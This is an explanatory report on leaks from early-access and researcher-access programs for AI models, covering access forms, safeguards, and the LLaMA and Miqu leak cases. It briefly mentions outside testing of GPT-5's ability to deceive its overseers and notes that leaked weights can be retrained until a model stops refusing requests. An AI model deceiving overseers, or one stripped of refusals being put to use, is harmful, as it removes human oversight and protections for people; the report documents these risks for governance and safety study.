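# Leaks from early-access and researcher-access programs for AI models

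## What do developers hand to early testers, and what can leak?

AI developers usually run early-access programs, in which chosen customers, creators or testers use a model before its public release. They sometimes also run researcher-access programs, in which approved researchers get a model, or deeper access to one, that the public does not get. Recipients normally agree not to share what they receive, but some have shared it anyway. In 2023 the files of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers, leaked onto the open internet. In 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models, and artists testing OpenAI's video generator Sora gave the public access to it. In 2026 outsiders gained access to models that Anthropic had reserved for approved partners. How much a developer loses in such a case depends largely on what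 it handed over.

### Why outsiders get a model early

Meta offered LLaMA under a noncommercial license and decided on applications case by case. It said the purpose was to support research. Few academics can afford to train a large model, and Meta argued that this had held back work on known faults such as bias and misinformation, in a blog post quoted in Silicon Republic's *Meta rolls out large language model amid Big Tech’s AI push*.

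Safety testing needs outsiders because a company's own staff may miss faults in their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for giving independent organizations early versions of its models. Before the release of GPT-5, such organizations tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, plan laboratory work and deceive its overseers. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tried the model with and without its safety measures to find out what it could do without restrictions. Developers also engage red-teamers, people asked to find a model's dangerous or faulty behavior before release. Governments test models too. In May 2026, the journalist Kashmira Konduparty reported on an agreement under which AI companies give early access to the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,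 in some cases with fewer restrictions on the model.

Customer trials have a commercial purpose. Anthropic calls them "standard practice across the industry" (Nolan, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, 2026). Before Claude Opus 4.6 launched, an engineer at the shopping platform Shopify had the model translate a large code library from one programming language to another, and engineers at the software company Lovable built apps with it to find where the model failed. Anthropic then published their remarks in *Behind the model launch*, so the trial produced publicity as well as bug reports.

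The newest reason for early access is to give people who repair software a head start over attackers, since a model that finds security flaws well is useful to both. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* began for this reason in April 2026, with a model called Claude Mythos Preview and roughly 50 organizations. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

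Restricted release has since spread to other developers, partly under government pressure. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In September Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Some restricted models differ from the public product only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5.2 as open only to approved partners and Claude Fable 5.2 as open to everyone. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has extra protections against misuse in hacking and biology. A leak from such a program can give outsiders abilities that the developer blocked for the public.

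### What the recipient holds

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes two ways a developer can share one. The developer can share it as information, by handing over a file of weights that people can inspect, copy and pass on, or as a tool, by keeping the file and letting people use the model in certain ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four arrangements matter most for early-access and researcher-access programs.

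| Form of access | What the recipient holds | What the developer can still see | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | The model's files, which run on the recipient's own machines | Nothing, unless the recipient reports it | Nothing; only the license terms remain |
| API access | A credential, such as a secret key, for sending requests from the recipient's own software | Requests and answers, for as long as it stores them | The credential, particular abilities, or the whole model |
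| Web tool | A login to a page or app | Requests and answers, for as long as it stores them | The login or the whole tool |
| Access through a partner's systems | A credential for the partner's service, usually a cloud platform | Whatever the partner's terms allow | The access, usually by way of the partner |

A developer that shares downloadable weights must take any precautions before the transfer, even if there are only a few recipients. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European data-protection guidelines, counts both openly published weights and weights shared with a single known partner as releases that nobody can withdraw. Holding back part of the package has not worked well either. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce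 text. Users could either get nothing out of it or find a substitute for the missing code online.

An API instead keeps the model on the developer's servers and gives the recipient a key that lets outside software send it requests. Anthropic keeps requests to its most capable models, and the answers, for 30 days under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in force since June 9, 2026. A small group of approved reviewers may open those that automated systems flag. The developer can also switch the model off. O'Brien describes how Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive. It could not have done this if customers had downloaded the models.

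Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three levels of API access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A tester with black-box access sends requests and reads answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal figures, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and sometimes the ability to train the model further. White-box access lets the tester inspect the model's full internal workings. Deeper access allows better tests but makes it harder to keep the model's details secret. A skilled tester can work out a model's size and design from the next-word probabilities, and with white-box access might reconstruct some of its weights. The line between lending a tool and giving away information is therefore less sharp than the table suggests, although it holds well for ordinary black-box users.

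A web tool offers less, because the recipient types into a page and cannot easily build the model into other software. It suits artists and other non-programmers, and the developer controls what the page can do.

When a partner hosts a model, a change in the partner's terms can change whether the developer sees users' requests. Participants in Project Glasswing could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Amazon's service, Bedrock, AWS's *Data retention* now states that Amazon keeps requests to the Fable 5 models for up to 30 days and may review them itself, while Anthropic does not receive them. When those models launched in June, the research firm Securosis quoted an Amazon notice with different terms, under which customers' data would leave Amazon's security boundary.

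### Weight leaks, access leaks and information leaks

A weight leak is an unauthorized release of a model's files. For example, a university lab might receive a model for a study of bias, and a doctoral student might upload the files to a file-sharing network so that friends can try it. Within a day, strangers in a dozen countries could have copies.

An access leak is unauthorized use of a model that the developer or a partner still hosts. For example, a security engineer at a bank might post their key to a restricted model in a private chat group. Twenty people might then use the key to send requests over a weekend before the developer disables it on Monday.

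An information leak reveals a model's name, outputs, abilities or release plans, but not the model itself. For example, a tester might post a screenshot showing an unreleased model's name, its answer to a hard mathematics problem and its planned launch date. Rivals and journalists learn these details, but nobody outside the program can use the model.

A weight leak is irreversible because anyone who has the file can copy it and run it without the developer. Sites that host code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take down their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits such removals with deterring many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. When testers discover a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, the developer can fix it for all users at once, but someone with a leaked file can ignore the fix and can also retrain the model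 until it stops refusing requests. A developer that plans to publish weights can prepare for this, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data, but weights meant for a few trusted recipients may have had no such preparation.

In an access leak, every request still goes through a server whose operator can refuse it. The developer can therefore stop further use, but it cannot recall the text, images or attack code that strangers have already produced. It must also notice the leak, which is hard. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. Only traffic stored over days or weeks reveals that one engineer's account has started to show the activity of twenty people.

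Leaked information, like a leaked file, cannot be made secret again. It usually does less damage than a leaked file, and the damage often fades when the developer announces the product.

### The usual safeguards

Developers ask people to apply and check who they are before giving them access. OpenAI accepted applications from safety researchers for its *Early access for safety testing* program until January 10, 2025. Anthropic's newer Glasswing partners first have to meet its security requirements. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), based partly on interviews with researchers, found that the selection process might lack the resources and openness needed to earn trust, and that developers could favor research that suited their own priorities.

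Testers also agree to legal terms. Recipients of downloadable weights accept a license that limits what they may do with the files, while testers of hosted models usually sign a confidentiality agreement. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published define confidential information broadly enough to cover unreleased models and anything they produce, and require testers to get written approval before publishing. Under such terms, even the screenshot in the example above would be a breach. A contract gives the developer grounds to act against someone who breaks it, but doesn't physically prevent a leak.

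Credentials make leaks harder if each belongs to one person. With a shared team password, the developer can see only which organization a request came from. Since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive cybersecurity models to protect their accounts with logins that resist phishing (the use of fake pages to steal passwords). Organizations may instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) combines this rule with identity checks and monitoring for misuse. Charnock and colleagues recommend further measures used in auditing in other industries, including temporary accounts that expire automatically and "least privilege", which means giving each tester only the access the task requires. They consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely.

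Logging records who connected and what they did, and revocation cancels a credential or closes a program. Revocation depends on logging, because a developer can revoke only the access it knows to be in the wrong hands. But logging can conflict with privacy. OpenAI has given some testers "zero data retention", under which it stores none of their requests, and banks and law firms want similar terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes an approach that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts while automated systems search them for signs of misuse, including stolen keys. Warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee reads the conversations. This works best against outside thieves, because if the leaker works for the customer, the developer has to rely on the customer to investigate its own staff.

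When testers can download a model's weights, developers rely almost entirely on vetting and the license to protect against leaks, because personal credentials, logs and revocation only work if users reach the model through a server. Developers can also watermark the weights with a hidden pattern that shows where a copy came from, which helps identify a leaker but does not recover the file.

### What counts as a leak from a program

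All these safeguards address breaches of trust, or losses of control, among people to whom a developer gave privileged access. These people include contractors who reach the developer's model through a vendor environment, meaning a supplier's computer systems. Theft of weights by an employee is a different problem, as is a break-in to the company's servers by a hacker who had no help from anyone in a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although LLaMA had leaked long before then. A developer's own mistakes are also a separate problem. Nolan reported one such case, in which a misconfigured content system at Anthropic revealed the existence of Claude Mythos in March 2026. Some cases involve both an outside attack and a failure of control inside the program, as when a hacker gets in with a key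 that a tester left unprotected, even if the tester meant no harm.

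## How did Meta's LLaMA weights escape a program for approved researchers?

Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA's weights under a noncommercial license. About a week after applications opened, someone put a copy on a public file-sharing network. Within days, an outsider found a working Meta download link inside that copy and used it to spread the files faster.

### Who could get LLaMA

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says the two largest models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and the smallest on 1 trillion. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on many tests. According to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, this version could run on a single A100,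 a data-center chip that cost a few dollars an hour to rent. People without a laboratory's budget therefore had a reason to want the files.

Meta invited applications from academics and from people affiliated with governments, civil society organizations or industry research laboratories anywhere in the world. Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta sent each person it approved a download link. Meta did not explain in its announcement how it would check applicants. A May 2023 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, describes a simple process in which people gave Meta their email address and could download the model once the company had vetted them. The Decoder, in *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream*, cited numerous Reddit comments claiming that Meta gave access without much questioning. These comments are weak evidence, because people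 who got access easily may have had obvious academic credentials, and nobody outside Meta knows how many applicants it turned away.

Meta does not appear to have published the number of people it approved. In July 2023, it reported more than 100,000 requests for access in *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (2023). That total covers nearly five months and may include many requests that Meta refused, so it is a poor guide to how many people had the files at the time of the leak.

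The New York Times (2023), citing five people familiar with the discussion, reported that Meta's legal and policy teams pushed back when researchers in Paris asked to release a model as open-source technology, which anyone could modify. The researchers called the model Genesis, apparently an early name for LLaMA. The program for approved researchers fell between the open release the Paris team wanted and keeping the model inside the company.

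### From 4chan to Meta's own GitHub page

The copy first appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers, so the file can keep spreading after the first poster goes offline, as long as others share it. Analytics India Magazine, in *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, traced the post to a thread where users tested chatbots' role-playing abilities, and dated it to about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, March 2. The Verge and CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, dated it to Friday, March 3. On either date, the restriction had lasted no more than a week.

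Somebody then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's official LLaMA page on GitHub, where Meta published the code for running the model. They did so through a pull request, a suggested change that a project's owner can accept or reject. Its title described the torrent as a way to "save bandwidth", and its text included the link to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the approval process. A second pull request offered a torrent of an alternative set of weights. Anyone can read a public GitHub project's pull requests, so visitors to the official page could find the unauthorized copy even if Meta never accepted the change.

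### The download link inside the torrent

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge in an interview on March 6, 2023, that he had started downloading the LLaMA torrent, but the estimated download time was more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a download script that still contained the personal link Meta had sent to an approved applicant. Presser believed that the leaker had left it there by accident. He posted the interview transcript online under his username, shawwn.

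The link still worked and led to Meta's server, which delivered the files at up to 220 megabytes a second. Presser shared his discovery on a web page called *llama-dl*, and its first version reported that he had downloaded all four models in 19 minutes and 21 seconds. The models totaled about 235 gigabytes, and the largest accounted for more than half of that.

Presser told his Twitter followers about the link, and Meta shut it off within about two hours. He noted the closure on his page at 2:43 a.m. US Central time. At first he accepted that the fast route was gone, but then he thought of a way to avoid the usual cost of sharing very large files. Storage companies normally charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers, so sharing a popular model can cost thousands of dollars. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had a storage service without that charge. Presser copied everything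 there in what he remembered as 90 minutes, and at 3:58 a.m. he announced that the new copy was ready. By the time of the interview, more than 140,000 people had seen his announcement, and he assumed that thousands had downloaded the model.

The table compares the three routes, using the speeds that Presser measured in early March.

| Source of the files | Speed | Time for all four models | Who could shut it down |
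|---|---|---|---|
| The torrent | About 11 megabytes a second | About 6 hours | No single party |
| Meta's server, through the leaked link | About 200 megabytes a second | 19 minutes | Meta |
| Presser's copy at Cloudflare | About 40 megabytes a second | 98 minutes | Presser or Cloudflare |

Meta evidently did not check who was using the link. It worked for Presser, who did not know the person who had received it, and would have worked for anyone else who opened the same file. Anyone with the torrent could have found the link from the first day, but Meta closed it only after Presser drew attention to it. Meta could cancel the link because it led to Meta's own server, but by then the torrent and Presser's copy did not depend on that server.

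Presser defended what he had done in *llama-dl*, saying he wanted individual hackers to be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He admitted that knowingly using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal, but he expected Meta to leave people alone, because suing them over a model it advertised as open source would damage its reputation among researchers. He also recalled the warnings about GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, which he thought had caused no wide-scale harm. He allowed that models might become dangerous within the next ten years.

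He also argued that his part made little difference, since determined people could already get LLaMA from the torrent. The files would have spread without him, but he made them easier to get. His copy cut the download from about six hours to under two, and it didn't require torrent software or volunteers to share the pieces.

### Was the copy genuine, and who leaked it?

Several researchers who had downloaded the leaked files told The Verge that the files were real. One of them, the machine-learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, compared them with the version Meta distributed officially and found that they matched. Presser's download provided a second check, because torrent software compares every piece of a file with a fingerprint stored in the torrent. When Presser pointed the software at the files he had fetched, it accepted them at once and began sharing them, which meant they were identical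 to the leaked ones.

Many early users were nevertheless disappointed with LLaMA's output. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's text-generation code, which made the model's word choice too random and did nothing to discourage repetition, so it tended to ramble about the same thing. After changing them, he judged the output close to GPT-3's. LLaMA also lacked the extra training that turns a text predictor into a helpful chatbot. Di Ferrante thought that anyone used to setting up servers for complex projects could get it running, given time and good instructions. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, considered hardware the main obstacle, because most people did not own machines that could run the largest version.

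Nobody appears to have publicly identified the leaker. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the copy came from. Presser doubted that a Meta employee was responsible, since the company was sending links to approved outsiders. He expected that Meta could match the leaked link to a name in its records. A match would show whose link it was, but someone else might have used it or posted the files. The link is still good evidence that the copy came from the researcher program, and nothing published so far points to a break-in at Meta.

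### How Meta responded

Meta did not deny the leak. Vice printed the company's fullest statement in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, where a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The spokesperson defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness, and said it was consistent with how Meta had shared earlier language models. Meta also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies.

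After the leak, Meta told The Register that it would continue to share LLaMA only with selected researchers (*LLaMA drama as Meta's mega language model leaks*, 2023). Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research practices. But the application process could no longer keep out anyone willing to use an unauthorized copy.

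Chris Meserole, who directed work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, thought this left Meta "in the worst place of all". He told CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, similarly argues that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright and wait for permission. It cites a team at Stanford University that had built its own version of LLaMA and was holding back the weights while it talked to Meta.

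Biderman told The Verge she worried that ignoring a company's good-faith attempt to share technology would make relations between researchers and the public more adversarial and make it harder for people to release things in the future. Her concern applied to the person who first posted the files and to everyone who downloaded them.

### The senators' questions

Three months later, on June 6, 2023, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that LLaMA's protections were so slight that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and must have anticipated abuse.

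The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria. They asked what technical and administrative safeguards Meta had used to keep the model from spreading beyond those researchers, what other measures it had considered, and whom it had consulted about the risk. They also asked about Meta's efforts to track the model since the leak and any changes to its sharing policies, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or letting them run the model in a "sandbox", a restricted environment on Meta's own systems. They requested answers by June 15.

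A press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), went a little further than the letter and described the vetting as apparently minimal. The senators had no figures to support this and were asking Meta for the facts that would settle it. They had more evidence for their criticism of Meta's preparation for misuse. Meta's technical paper and accompanying documentation contained measurements of bias but few details about preventing abuse. In the senators' comparison, LLaMA would write a message from a person pretending to be someone's son in need of money, but ChatGPT refused.

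Meta does not seem to have published a reply. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment, but that he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research" at a company meeting that week. Others responded to the senators. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk, because the models were smaller and less capable than the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He added that a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model with 40 billion parameters, so he thought keeping LLaMA private would have made little difference to the spread of such models. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, saw the senators' letter as an attempt to intimidate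 companies that release open models.

These replies addressed the risk of making LLaMA's weights public but not the senators' questions about the program, such as how Meta had chosen recipients and why it had expected them not to share the files.

### Was it really a leak?

The senators put "leak" in quotation marks, implying that Meta had come close to publishing the model itself. Some evidence supports this view. Meta distributed the complete files to people all over the world through links that anyone could use. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued publicly for sharing, telling The New York Times in May 2023 that "the platform that will win will be the open one." Meta also stood to gain if developers built on its technology while OpenAI and Google kept theirs closed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, made this point in the week after the leak, describing Meta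 as trying to exploit an "open access" niche to set itself apart. Press descriptions of the release also varied. VentureBeat called LLaMA open source, and The Decoder later settled on "half-published, half-leaked."

Meta's behavior in March 2023 suggests that it did not plan the leak. The company shut off the leaked link within hours of Presser's post, called a copy on GitHub an unauthorized distribution, and kept its approval process running. It had some reason to expect the restriction to hold, since it had shared earlier language models with researchers in a similar way. Vice called the LLaMA case the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model, which suggests that the earlier arrangements had not failed so visibly. LeCun's remark to the Times, made about two months after the leak, shows that he favored openness, but not that Meta intended the weights to leak.

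Meta's next steps can support either side. In June, VentureBeat reported on plans for a commercial version in *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*. On July 18, Meta released Llama 2, including the weights, free of charge for research and commercial use. It argued that open release was safer because many developers could test the models, find problems and fix them quickly. In June, Zuckerberg had defended open release partly by arguing that Meta's models were still limited, and accepted that the policy would need another look if AI ever reached superintelligence. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests for the new models in the first week, compared with about 100,000 for the original LLaMA in nearly five months.

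The leak changed the choice Meta faced when it released Llama 2 in July. Developers around the world had been working with LLaMA for months, so if Meta had restricted the successor, it would have lost their interest without regaining control of the first model. The release therefore doesn't prove, as a skeptic could argue, that Meta had never much minded losing that control.

Meta also prepared Llama 2 for the public in ways that it had not prepared LLaMA. It trained conversational versions with safety in mind, and its staff and outside testers tried to make them misbehave. It published a guide for developers and, as Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported, a policy against using the model for illegal purposes or to harass, mislead or defraud people. These steps could not prevent misuse by people who had the files, but they suggest that Meta thought a public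 release needed more work than a release to researchers, and LLaMA had reached the public without that work.

LLaMA's release is best described as a leak that Meta could have foreseen. Somebody shared the files without Meta's permission, so the release was unauthorized however predictable it was. Its predictability does affect how much of the blame belongs to Meta, and on that question the senators have the stronger case, although they overstated what they knew about the vetting. Meta only had to consider what would happen if one recipient leaked the files, without needing to know who it would be.

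### What approval could not protect

Meta checked whether applicants belonged to the groups the program was meant to serve. A position at a university or research laboratory shows that a person could make good use of a model. It is much weaker evidence that the person will keep the files private, and it does not show whether they agree with the reasons for restricting access. Even a careful recipient might lose control of a copy through a shared computer or a stolen password.

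Stricter vetting would probably have reduced these risks, if only by reducing the number of copies. But each approved person would still have received all the files and could have uploaded them in an evening. The API or sandbox that the senators asked about would have removed this weakness by keeping the weights on Meta's machines. It would also have limited the research since, as the senators wrote, having the full model allows kinds of testing and development that are harder with closed systems.

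## How did a customer's employee come to leak a Mistral model?

Less than a year after the LLaMA leak, another restricted model appeared online, this time from Mistral AI, a young Paris company. Mistral had given the model to a few business customers, and an employee of one of them leaked a copy. Mistral's chief executive confirmed this within days. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but did not ask for the files to be removed. Two of Mistral's three founders had led work on LLaMA at Meta, so the company had good reason to know that shared weights could leak.

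### The upload and the guessing

VentureBeat reported that a user called miqudev posted a model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face on or about January 28, 2024. Second State (2024), a blog by the makers of software for running such models, dated the upload a day or two earlier. An anonymous user then linked to the files on 4chan, the message board where the LLaMA torrent had first appeared. VentureBeat said the two users might be the same person.

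The uploader explained very little. The model's description page, *miqu 70b*, called it the "first model in the potential series", recommended a few settings and listed the prompt format as "Mistral". It did not name a developer or a license.

Users who tried the model were impressed, and several theories about its origin circulated over the next few days. Some thought it was Mistral Medium, the company's best model at the time, which customers could use only through an API. Others thought it was an older experiment, or suspected a rogue employee at Mistral or one of its customers. Some thought Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it often released models without explanation. A Hugging Face discussion titled *Performance* raised a more skeptical theory, that somebody had blended existing public models and called the result a leak to attract attention.

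### How good were the clues?

The prompt format, the pattern of markers that shows a model where a user's message begins and ends, was weak evidence. Mistral's format was public because the company had already released open models, so anyone could have trained a model to use it. Anyone could also have typed the word "Mistral" on the page.

The model's name was also weak evidence of its origin. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a copy stored at lower precision. That guess fitted the files, but the uploader had chosen the name and could have meant it to mislead. The name also sounds like Miku, a Japanese virtual singer, and another user soon added a video called miku.mp4 to the page.

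Benchmark scores were more informative. One developer reported on January 31 that Miqu scored just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Mistral had announced a score of 8.6 for Medium, which Willison recorded in December. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests, and beat Mistral Medium in some. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. But TechBriefly (2024) described a trial in which Miqu did not outperform Mixtral.

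Two unrelated models can get the same score, so these results could not show who had made Miqu. They did narrow the list of possible makers, because few organizations could train a model of that size and quality.

The most telling clue was that Miqu's answers resembled Mistral Medium's, since wording and habits are more distinctive than a test score. Users who compared the two noticed similar habits of response, although Miqu seemed weaker on harder problems. These were informal impressions, and a developer could have produced the same resemblance by training another model on Mistral Medium's answers. But Mistral had opened its API in December, which left only a few weeks for such training, so a leak was the simpler explanation.

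Together the clues were good evidence that the model came from Mistral and weaker evidence that it was Mistral Medium. In *AI 49 bioweapon testing begins*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz cited an 89% chance that the leak was real and that the model was Mistral Medium.

### What Mistral's chief executive confirmed

On January 31, 2024, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive and co-founder, responded to the speculation in a post on X. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had trained and "distributed quite openly".

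Mensch also said that Mistral had made the model from Llama 2, which Meta had released to the public in July 2023. Mistral wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers, so it trained Llama 2's weights further as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster. The main stage of that training ended on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B. That was September 27, 2023, according to Mistral AI's list of key dates, so the leaked model was about four months old. Mensch added that the company had made good progress since then and that readers should "stay tuned".

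Mensch's statement traced the copy to a customer with early access, which ruled out a hoax or a break-in at Mistral. It is also the only public source for most of these facts. He did not name the customer or the employee, and he did not explain how Mistral had worked out who was responsible, though the watermark may have helped.

He also did not say whether the model was Mistral Medium, though Second State reported that many people took his post as a subtle confirmation. Mistral had described Medium in December as a "prototype", and Miqu may have been an early version of it or a separate model trained on similar data. Miqu's slightly weaker results don't prove that it was a different model, because quantization alone can reduce a model's quality.

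### Why customers had the files

Mistral had planned from the beginning to give customers its models' weights. Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, published the company's pitch to investors, the *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*. In it, the founders argued that OpenAI and its competitors were limiting their own market by offering models only through an API. A business that used such an API had to send its own data and its users' data to a model it could not inspect, usually in a public cloud, and might also expose personal data to another country's laws.

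Mistral's founders proposed to let customers run its models on private clouds or even on their own devices. They promised that customers would always have access to a model's design and trained weights, whether or not the model was open source. This would let customers connect a model more closely to their own software. The founders would not release the strongest models publicly, and these would be "reserved for negotiated access".

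Mensch's description of the leaked model fits the plan written for investors well, though the plan does not prove what Mistral later did. In McKinsey's interview *Creating a European AI unicorn*, he also said that Mistral licensed its weights so that a customer's technical team could modify them at will.

The timing helps explain why Mistral started from Meta's Llama 2. Mistral had hired its first employee in June 2023 and told investors that it wanted trial integrations with businesses by the end of March 2024. Retraining Llama 2 gave the company a large model to show customers while it was still developing its own large models.

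Under this arrangement, Mistral lost the controls that an API provides. Mowshowitz was baffled that an employee of an early-access customer could leak a model's weights at all. It was possible partly because a customer needs the weights to run a model on its own machines. But not every employee who uses the model needs to be able to copy it. A customer can keep the files on a server where only a few administrators can access them, and let everyone else send requests to the model. Neither Mistral nor the customer has said whether the customer did this.

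Mistral continued the practice. When it launched Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it did not release the weights to the public but let customers run the model on their own systems with four or more graphics processors, as Willison noted in *Medium is the new large*.

### Why only quantized copies circulated

miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, held three versions of the same model. The smallest, which miqudev uploaded first, stored each weight in roughly two bits and took up 25.5 gigabytes. The others used roughly four and five bits and took up 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. At the usual 16 bits, 70 billion weights need about 140 gigabytes, so even the largest file was about a third of the full size.

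The smaller files were useful to the people who found them. Second State's developers ran the model on a compact Nvidia Jetson computer in their office and used the two-bit version to test its reasoning. They told it that they had five apples today and had eaten three last week, then asked how many they had now. Miqu answered correctly, but the much smaller Mistral 7B did not.

It is less clear why the employee didn't leak a full-precision copy. Mistral may have given the customer only a quantized model because it was cheaper to run, so the employee had no full-precision copy to leak. Or the employee may have had the full-precision files and quantized them to make them easier to upload and use. Mensch's statement is compatible with both explanations.

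An apparently unquantized version appeared within days, and Labonne recommended it. According to Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a user called 152334H had made it by converting the leaked five-bit file back to a 16-bit format, so it was not a second leak. The conversion let the model work with more software, including tools for blending it with other models, but could not restore the precision that quantization had removed.

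### A request for credit

Mensch responded to the leak by commenting on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", VentureBeat reported. The Decoder took this as a joke and saw no sign that Mistral planned to have the files removed. Meta, by contrast, had responded to the LLaMA leak with takedown requests.

There is no public evidence that Mistral ever sought a takedown. Hugging Face's public log, *takedown notices*, includes Meta's March 6, 2023 notice about LLaMA but nothing from Mistral between the Miqu upload and February 9, 2024, when interest in the leak was highest. Mistral could have made a private request, but that is unlikely because the files stayed up.

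Some users asked for the model to be removed. One cited Mensch's post in a report titled *Ethical issue(s)* and argued that Hugging Face should take the model down unless the uploader explained its origin. The user wrote that leaving it up would disrespect Mistral's contributions to open-source AI and discourage other organizations from sharing their work. Most of those who replied objected. One answered that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak, and another promised to upload the files again if they were removed. BarraHome's page, *Ethical issue(s)*, records that on February 7 a user reported the converted copy as "stolen from Mistral" and closed the report the same day.

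Hugging Face still listed the original three files in May 2025, more than a year after the leak. In August 2026 it was still hosting *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, one of the models that users later built from Miqu. The model's page links to the "leaked model" and recommends Mistral's newer official models. It also credits Mistral as the original developer, which is the attribution that Mensch asked for.

### Why was the response so mild?

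One explanation is that Mistral no longer considered the model worth protecting. Mensch called it old, and the company must have known that a replacement was close, since it released a stronger model, Mistral Large, on February 26, less than four weeks after his statement. Takedowns would also have achieved little, because users already had copies and were offering to repost them.

But Miqu was still valuable despite its age. In January, it performed almost as well as the best model Mistral was selling, and anyone with suitable hardware could run it for free. Mistral stood to lose some API customers, at least until it released Mistral Large. The model's age is a better explanation for why Mistral could tolerate the leak than for why its chief executive joked about it.

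The other explanation is that Mistral welcomed the publicity. The leak had people comparing a small French company's work with GPT-4, and Mensch used the attention to hint at what was coming. After his hint, VentureBeat and The Decoder both told readers to expect a Mistral model on a par with GPT-4. The episode also suited the company's image. Mistral had announced its first model by posting a download link without explanation. 404 Media's *260 million AI company releases chatbot that gives detailed instructions on murder* described this as hard not to read as an ideological statement. Demanding that Hugging Face remove the files would probably have annoyed many of the developers Mistral was trying to win over.

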